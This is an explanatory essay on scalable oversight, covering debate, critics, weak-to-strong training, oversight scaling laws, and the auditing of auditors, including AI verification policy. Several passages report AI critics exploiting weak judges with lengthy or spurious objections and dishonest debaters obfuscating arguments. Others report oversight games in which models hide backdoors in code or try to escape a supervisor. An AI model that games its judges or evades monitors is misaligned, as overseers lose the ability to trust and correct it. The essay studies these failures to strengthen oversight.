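Later results are less encouraging. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared rewards based on majority votes with rewards based on the model's confidence, measured by how far its next-word probabilities are from being equal. In long training runs, every model failed in some way except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specializes in mathematics. That model stayed stable with majority votes but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence. Shafayat and colleagues had used a larger model from the same specialized family, so their early success may not be typical.

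*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when such rewards can replace verification, but still describes the question as unsettled. It notes that some reported gains may have come from test problems the models had already seen, or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Debate

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a judge supervise AI systems that are better than the judge at the task. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed one of the best-known methods. One AI system answers a question, a second argues against the answer, and a person decides who wins. The two systems can narrow the dispute step by step to something the person can check.

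*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function to defend it, and the critic then disputes a single step, which uses a library of existing code. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company uses.

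Debate can save the judge a lot of work. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. The debaters pick a path down through the levels, and the judge examines only the claim at the end. The method depends on an honest debater being able to find the false claim in a dishonest argument and keep pointing to it.

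Kenton and colleagues tested a short form of debate in training. The same model acted as the generator, which solved the problem, and as the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. If the generator won a share r of the judge's votes, the critic's reward was 1 − r.

| What decided the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge who also read a critique | 74.7% |
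| Check of the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer check. This was a modest gain of two points of accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy no longer fell after its peak. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. That stability matters more than a slightly higher peak to a developer who can't tell when to stop.

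The success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate probably produces a critic that exploits the judge by default. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which they discuss, the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both groups of researchers could see the problem because they knew the right answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would have trouble telling an effective critic from a long-winded one.

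In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined a judge's verdicts without training any models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the baseline, the strong model argued for its solution unopposed, while in the debates a critic could agree or disagree with it. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

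| Debater | Judge | Tasks the debater solves alone | Tasks the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

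The changes for the second and third pairs are small enough to be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read.

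Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues admit. The result also depended on the instructions, since a simpler prompt cut the gain for the first pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points. But the finding is plausible, because a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to offer, and a judge who accepts a critique without checking it is just trusting the critic instead of whoever did the work.

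It is less clear how far these results apply to human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title. This doesn't directly conflict with Elasky and colleagues' study, because their critics could agree, whereas the debaters in the 2026 paper had to defend assigned statements for three rounds and could not concede. If people make better use of arguments than weak models do, experiments with AI judges may understate how much debate could help human judges.

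### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can succeed without a persuasive lie by breaking an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

Suppose a planning program generates 1,000 technical claims in support of an unsafe dam. Exactly one is false, and no one can tell which. The critic has to pick one claim to dispute and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The judge will usually examine a true claim, and the program will win.

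Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's job to avoid this. In their prover-estimator debate:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue in the same way with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

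The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give each of the 1,000 claims about the dam a probability of 99.9 percent. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, which is much too low to approve a dam. The prover could object that one of the probabilities is too low. But if it picks a claim at random and gains or loses according to the size of the error, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so on average it gains nothing.

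Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. However, an honest prover can lose. If all 1,000 claims had been true, the estimator could have given the same probabilities, the prover could have gained only 0.001 by correcting one, and the judge would have rejected a sound argument.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities don't much affect the conclusion. For example, the program could run five independent tests of the dam, any three of which would show that it is safe. Even if the estimator lowered its probability for each test from 99.9 to 90 percent, the chance that at least three succeed would still be above 99 percent.

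The guarantee therefore assumes that true answers have at least one stable argument and that the prover can find it. If a true answer has no stable argument, the method errs on the side of caution and rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on very exact values for many vague judgments. This is sensible for questions about dams, but a long mathematical proof would be a poor fit for the method because it depends on every step.

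The support for this method consists of proofs about players who choose their best strategies, but training may not produce such players, as critics at Google DeepMind suggest. An earlier version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

### Critics of critics

A judge who can't evaluate an answer may still be able to evaluate an objection to it, such as "the estimate on page 40 leaves out the cost of the land." If the objection is also hard to evaluate, a second critic can examine it, and so on. This assumes that each critique is easier to judge than what it criticizes, much as checking an answer can be easier than finding it.

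The second critic matters because critics often raise false alarms. Suppose 20 percent of plans have a serious flaw. The first critic finds 80 percent of these flaws but also invents a flaw in 30 percent of the sound plans. For every 1,000 plans, it makes 160 real objections and 240 invented ones, so only 40 percent of its objections are real. If a second critic supports 90 percent of the real objections and 20 percent of the invented ones, 144 real and 48 invented objections remain, and 75 percent are real. But if the second critic makes the same mistakes as the first and supports 90 percent of the invented objections too, the share of real objections stays at 40 percent.

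Recent evidence is mixed on whether replying to a critique helps. Elasky and colleagues found that letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference, since one independent critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply helped in training. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge faster, but adding a round in which the generator answered the critique made up for this. Replies may therefore matter mostly when the judge is very weak or when the critic is learning to exploit the judge.

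A more basic worry is that critics may not keep up with the models they judge. According to earlier work that Elasky and colleagues discuss, larger models are better critics, but their answers are also harder to criticize. Critiques will keep helping only if critics improve at least as fast as answers become harder to criticize, which may not hold for models far more capable than today's.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

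The simplest proposal is to train a strong model on a weak judge's verdicts and hope that it outperforms the judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this weak-to-strong generalization. It also describes recursive reward modeling, a chained version in which models that have learned to predict human preferences help train more capable ones.

The approach assumes that the student already has the relevant knowledge and that the teacher's mistakes have no simple pattern. Suppose the auditor labels 1,000 old plans as good or bad and gets 200 wrong. If her mistakes are random, a student looking for a general rule will tend to find the correct one, because no other rule fits the labels as well. But if all 200 mistakes are plans for sound dams that she marked as bad, a rule that treats dams as bad will fit her labels better than the correct rule. A capable student will learn her prejudice and may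 apply it more consistently than she did.

In Kenton and colleagues' run with a judge alone, the judge got 66.7 percent of the new problems right when it had to solve them itself. The student started slightly below that level and surpassed the judge, reaching 72.6 percent. It then learned the patterns in the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy fell.

That judge never changed, and neither did the stored majority answers that kept Shafayat and colleagues' model stable. But the student could influence the judge's verdict by writing differently, which it could not do with a stored answer. Developers can prevent a student from influencing a weak teacher's answers by recording them beforehand, but only for questions that the teacher can answer without seeing the student's work.

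### What happens as the gap grows

In all these experiments the judge was only somewhat weaker than the system it judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with one side that tries to supervise and another that tries to get past it. They then rated the models in each role with the Elo system from chess, in which

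chance that the supervisor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating) / 400))

A supervisor with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating, which came from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In most of the games, one or both sides improved roughly in line with general ability, though not at the same rate.

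The researchers also considered a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first supervisor, skill at both roles rises point for point with general ability, and a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Their formula then gives the following results.

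| Stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Adding stages makes each step smaller and safer but creates more places to fail, and here four stages are best. The chain helps only because of the supervisor's advantage. Without it, the success rate falls from about 1 percent with a single stage to about 0.3 percent with four.

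Engels and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the chance of success with the best number of stages when the final system is 400 points ahead. With a lead that large, people would be expected to prefer the stronger chatbot's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
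| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do much better than the other games, but its 51.7 percent is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. A coin toss would almost never win the other games. The estimates for all four games generally fall further as the gap grows.

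These figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts for real systems. The models were from early 2025 or before, they tried to deceive only because they were instructed to, and the calculation treats the stages as independent. The Backdoor Code result is also less alarming than the totals, since stronger models succeeded more often mainly because their faulty programs worked as intended, not because the faults were harder to spot.

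The general pattern still limits what developers can conclude from the successes. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, and the best student solved about three quarters. A word limit that keeps such a contest fair may not keep it fair when the judge can solve almost none of the problems, and by then developers may have no answer key to check against.

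## Who checks the checker, and where can the chain stop?

When nobody has an answer key for a system's work, it is also hard to tell how good the system's judge is. The judge may need its own judge, as the town's auditor may need an auditor, and the series has no obvious end. Whether this is a problem depends on what each new checker is supposed to add.

### Harmful and harmless regresses

Suppose a town council rules that an auditor's verdict doesn't count until a second auditor has approved her work, that the second auditor's approval doesn't count until a third has approved his work, and so on. Even an endless line of auditors couldn't make the first verdict count, because each would be waiting for the next. Now suppose the council gives every verdict some weight and thinks another check would add a little more. The checks can still go on forever, but the council can stop at any point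 and keep what it has learned.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that are themselves a reason to reject a theory from regresses that reveal some other fault in it. The council's first rule belongs to the second group because it never explains how any verdict comes to count. The problem of the criterion leads to the same difficulty because it rests on the demand that people approve a method before they learn anything from it.

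In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress to attack the idea that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. That planning would need earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replied that an endless series doesn't refute a theory by itself. He calls a regress of decisions harmless if the decision stops changing after some level, and vicious if it never settles. By this test, the town can stop at two auditors if a third and all later ones would only confirm what the second concluded. They might all be confirming a mistake, but more auditors of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

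### When another check costs more than it saves

Suppose a plan has a 10 percent chance of containing an error that would cost the town $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. Each check costs $10 and catches 80 percent of the errors that remain.

| Number of checks | Saved by the last check | Spent on checks | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $100 | $100 |
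| 1 | $80 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 2 | $16 | $20 | $4 | $24 |
| 3 | $3.20 | $30 | $0.80 | $30.80 |

Two checks are enough, because the third would cost $10 and save $3.20. In general, if an error has probability p and cost L, and each check catches a share c of the remaining errors, then

saving from check number n = p × L × c × (1 − c)^(n − 1)

The town should stop before the first check that saves less than it costs. Someone who insists on certainty will object to the 0.4 percent chance of an error that remains after two checks, but the town would lose money by satisfying them. Higher stakes justify more checks, though not many more. If the error would cost $1 million instead of $1,000, six checks would be enough, since the sixth saves $25.60 and the seventh $5.12.

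The calculation assumes that every check catches 80 percent of what the earlier ones missed, which is too optimistic when checkers tend to miss the same errors. In an extreme case, every auditor catches the same 80 percent of errors and misses the rest. The first auditor still saves $80, but the second saves nothing, and an expected loss of $20 remains however many the town hires. The town should then stop after one auditor or look for a different kind of check. A surveyor whose method catches 80 percent of what the auditors miss would still save $16.

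### Deciding how long to deliberate

Someone also has to work out the 10 percent and the 80 percent. Suppose a consultant would charge $8 to do this. A planner who always has one check done faces a total cost of $30, and would learn from the consultant's figures that a second check reduces it to $24. The $6 saved is less than the fee, so the planner should not hire the consultant, but can't know that without the figures. The planner could pay someone else to estimate whether the consultant is worth hiring, but would then face the same question about that person's fee.

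Mongin presents a small model of this regress, adapted from his 1988 work with Walliser, in which a company's best level of output depends on the wage it pays.

1. The company has its programmers work out a rule that gives the best output for every possible wage.
2. The programmers cost money, and a rule with many different outputs costs more to program than a rule with only one. At any given wage, a rule that always names the best output for that wage would earn just as much from production. Once the company counts the programming cost, it therefore prefers the simpler rule.
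3. Choosing the right simple rule for each possible wage takes another calculation, which has its own cost. When the company counts that cost too, the same argument overturns the second calculation, and so on.

No calculation in the series includes its own cost, and the recommended method never stops changing. Mongin concludes that optimizing can be irrational here. He acknowledges that this result depends on his assumptions, particularly that the same wage affects costs at every level. A company could also escape the regress by optimizing up to some level and then stopping, although it might stop at a bad point.

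Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reaches a more hopeful result by a different method. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a mystery payment, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could also try to use a computer to test the number and, if that looks difficult, could first buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Each new option brings new uncertainty and further options for reducing it. Lipman proves that if a theorist continues this series far enough, beyond every finite step, it reaches a fixed point, where the list of options already includes every way the agent has of thinking further about them. The agent then picks whichever option seems best, with no higher decision left to make.

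Only the theorist has to work through the endless series, not the agent. But the result doesn't show that the agent chooses well. Lipman allows for perceptions that are "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate", so a planner who mistakenly perceives the bridge as the best option will still choose it. Lin (2014) describes the philosophical problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop, since everyone does stop somewhere. In practice, the town could adopt a fixed rule, such as two checks for every plan above a certain price, and change it if too many errors get through. This doesn't prove that the rule is the best one, but the town can improve it with experience, without a new calculation for every plan.

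### Guards in a circle

So far we have assumed that checkers are honest, but some auditors are lazy or take bribes. The economist Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to this problem. Its title echoes the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned husbands that they couldn't trust the guards they set over their wives. A guard for the guards would need another guard, and Hurwicz remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

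He suggested that three guards might be enough. Guard 1 protects the treasure and watches guard 3, who watches guard 2, who watches guard 1. The circle works if being watched is enough to make a person behave honestly, which is a strong condition. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the guards can collude, because each has indirect power over the guard who watches him. Suppose guard 1 steals from the treasure and pays guard 2 to keep quiet. Guard 3 should report guard 2, but guard 3 is himself watched by guard 1, the thief.

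Strulovici then considers a chain in which every monitor instead has a new monitor. The monitors care only about money. Keeping them honest becomes more and more expensive because they can take bribes to hide what they find, they can make false accusations, and their investigations sometimes fail.

1. A monitor who catches a liar could take a bribe from him. To prevent this, the reward for exposing the liar has to be at least as large as the liar's punishment, since he would pay up to that amount to avoid it.
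2. The reward also tempts the monitor to invent accusations, so he has to fear punishment too. If he would be punished for only half of his false accusations, the punishment must be at least twice the reward.
3. The next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that punishment, or he would take a bribe.

Rewards have to double with every further monitor, so if the first monitor's reward is $100, the eleventh's is $102,400. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in such a chain will investigate honestly, because each one's honesty depends on the next one's.

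The proof does not apply if some monitors are honest for their own reasons. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors". He thought they existed but were rare, and that well-run societies try to choose their judges from among them. Some enforcement needs no person, as in his example of a parking lot device that slashes the tires of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. In mathematics, a proof checker with a small trusted core does a similar job, since it cannot be bribed.

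Hurwicz also argued that a chain can end with voters. If the police take bribes and their elected supervisors tolerate it, voters can remove the supervisors, and they have a reason to do so because they suffer from the crime. A chain can also end with ambitious officials. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests and advanced their own careers.

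These solutions address dishonesty, not honest mistakes. If three auditors all rate bridges too highly, they can check each other faithfully in a circle and still approve a bad one. Voters may notice that the bridge is bad, but only after the town has paid for it.

### Testing the monitor

An employer can sometimes test a monitor without hiring another one. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) designed a contract for monitors whose work takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see. Rahman's 2010 draft begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to count the money in the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he can make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

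In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Bob has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage.

The same idea works when the monitor watches a worker. Rahman calls the worker Friday and the monitor Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk, and pays Robinson only if Robinson's report matches the instruction. Suppose that on 90 percent of days the owner tells Friday to work. Robinson earns $2 for correctly reporting that Friday worked and $18 for correctly reporting that he shirked, and watching Friday costs Robinson $1 in effort.

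| What Robinson does | Average gain per day |
|---|---|
| Always reports that Friday worked, without looking | 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 |
| Always reports that Friday shirked, without looking | 0.1 × $18 = $1.80 |
| Watches Friday and reports what he sees | $1.80 + $1.80 − $1 = $2.60 |

Robinson does best by watching Friday. Friday also has a reason to follow his instructions, because the owner pays him only when he was told to work and Robinson confirms that he did. Nobody has to watch Robinson, because the owner already knows what Robinson should report.

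Robinson might find a shortcut that no test could distinguish from real monitoring. Rahman answers that such a shortcut is harmless. If Robinson's reports vary with Friday's behavior exactly as they would if he were watching, they still reveal when Friday shirks.

Many organizations test their monitors in this way. Rahman cites airport security managers who add images of bombs to the screens that inspectors watch, and police departments that drop wallets containing marked money near their own officers. Companies that use Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pay people for small tasks, such as rating images, sometimes include images whose quality they already know. The town could likewise slip an old plan with a known flaw into the auditor's pile.

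Rahman discusses the contract's weaknesses. Friday could tell Robinson about his instructions, and then neither would have to make any effort. The owner also loses a day's work whenever Friday shirks on request, although Friday could instead do something harmless, such as change the color of his socks. Making the tests rarer reduces this loss but requires larger rewards. If Friday shirked only one day in a thousand, the $18 reward would have to rise to $1,800 to have the same effect. Strulovici adds that the owner and the worker may collude against the monitor.

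Tests with planted flaws also can't measure how well an auditor finds flaws that nobody knows about, because the tester has to know the right answer. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, too. In Tsui's experiments, language models missed most of the errors that other models had made naturally, even when the errors seemed to come from a user.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who can find a flaw may still have a reason not to report it. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost an estimated 40,000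 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, which had four parts.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
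- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

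Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new system reduced such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the improvement, rather than a better choice of auditors.

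Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 percent. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished large violations most severely. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

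Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the parts support each other. For example, repeated readings do little to deter a lenient auditor if the plant can still reward him by hiring him again, and higher pay does little if he can also accept a side payment. Separate, non-randomized evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus improved reporting on its own.

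In Gujarat, the auditors checked the plants, the colleges checked the auditors, and nobody regularly checked the colleges. The colleges also did most of the final pollution measurements, so they could have made the same errors both times. But they measured both groups of plants in the same way, and an error that affected both groups equally wouldn't explain the difference between them. They also never worked as auditors for these plants, so they had no clients among them to please. The chain could stop at the colleges because they measured pollution directly and had little reason to lie about the results.

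### Referees for AI companies

AI companies are now in a similar position to Gujarat's factories before audits became mandatory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. But Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, points out that neither law provides a way to verify that companies follow their own plans. Early drafts of both laws included audit provisions but didn't settle who would perform the audits or who would assess the auditors. Legislators removed those provisions.

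Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, a group called The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53. Ball writes that the dispute took place on social media because no trusted body existed to settle it, and compares this to a world in which companies had to publish their accounts but nobody audited them. In the United States, private firms audit public companies' accounts, a private nonprofit writes the accounting standards, and a federal agency oversees the nonprofit. This chain of checkers has a government body near the top, much like the one Hurwicz thought voters could keep working.

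Ball wants private organizations to do the same for AI developers, since he doubts that governments could recruit enough experts. (He advises several organizations in this field and owns a small share of an AI insurance startup.) AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading version of the idea. The government would decide what safety results it wants and license independent verification organizations, which would compete to certify that developers achieve those results. The scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this approach, which she calls "regulatory markets".

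| Place | Proposal or law | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers | Introduced in the House in July |
| California | SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits | Failed |
| Connecticut | A pilot program allows up to five verifiers, whose approval helps a company in court without fully protecting it | Enacted in the spring |
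| Virginia | A state commission is to study the idea | Study ordered |

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these plans. A verifier known to be strict might then lose customers to a lenient one. Evidence from Gujarat supports this concern, since certification and the threat of losing it didn't keep auditors honest there. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first had more business at stake.

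AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also loses money if the assessment is too low. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost its insurer $1 billion. The fair premium is $10 million a year. An insurer that puts the chance at 0.1 percent and charges $1 million will lose an average of $9 million a year. A verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee and might never face consequences.

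But this incentive works slowly when accidents are rare. An insurer that undercharges in this way still has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and its low price may win it customers. The insurer also has no financial reason to worry about damage above its payout. If an accident causes $50 billion in damage and the policy covers $1 billion, the premium reflects only a fiftieth of the harm. And an insurer still needs a way to find out how risky a developer is. Ball suggests that insurers could require verification before offering a policy. The insurer would then have a reason to want a strict verifier, even if the developer preferred a lenient one.

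Legislators could also keep the verifiers and copy the Gujarat reforms. A central fund could collect fees from developers and pay verifiers, the government could assign verifiers at random, and a second team could repeat some of their tests. The government could add Rahman's method by giving verifiers a model with a hidden fault that the government already knows about. Random assignment offers less protection when there are only a few verifiers, because a developer can try to please all of them. Repeat tests would also be harder to copy, because a second team can measure a factory's smoke again two weeks later, but no comparable instrument exists for the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster.

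International agreements have not yet settled who should do the checking. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The more modest Paris Call of November 9 states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The French president said that participants in the Paris talks supported independent public assessments of advanced models, according to *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026).

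The Paris Call's commitments are weaker than that. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signers promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks effective enforcement. If companies can decide when outside testing is appropriate, they have more freedom than Gujarat's factories had under the old system, which let factories choose their auditors but required them to have one.
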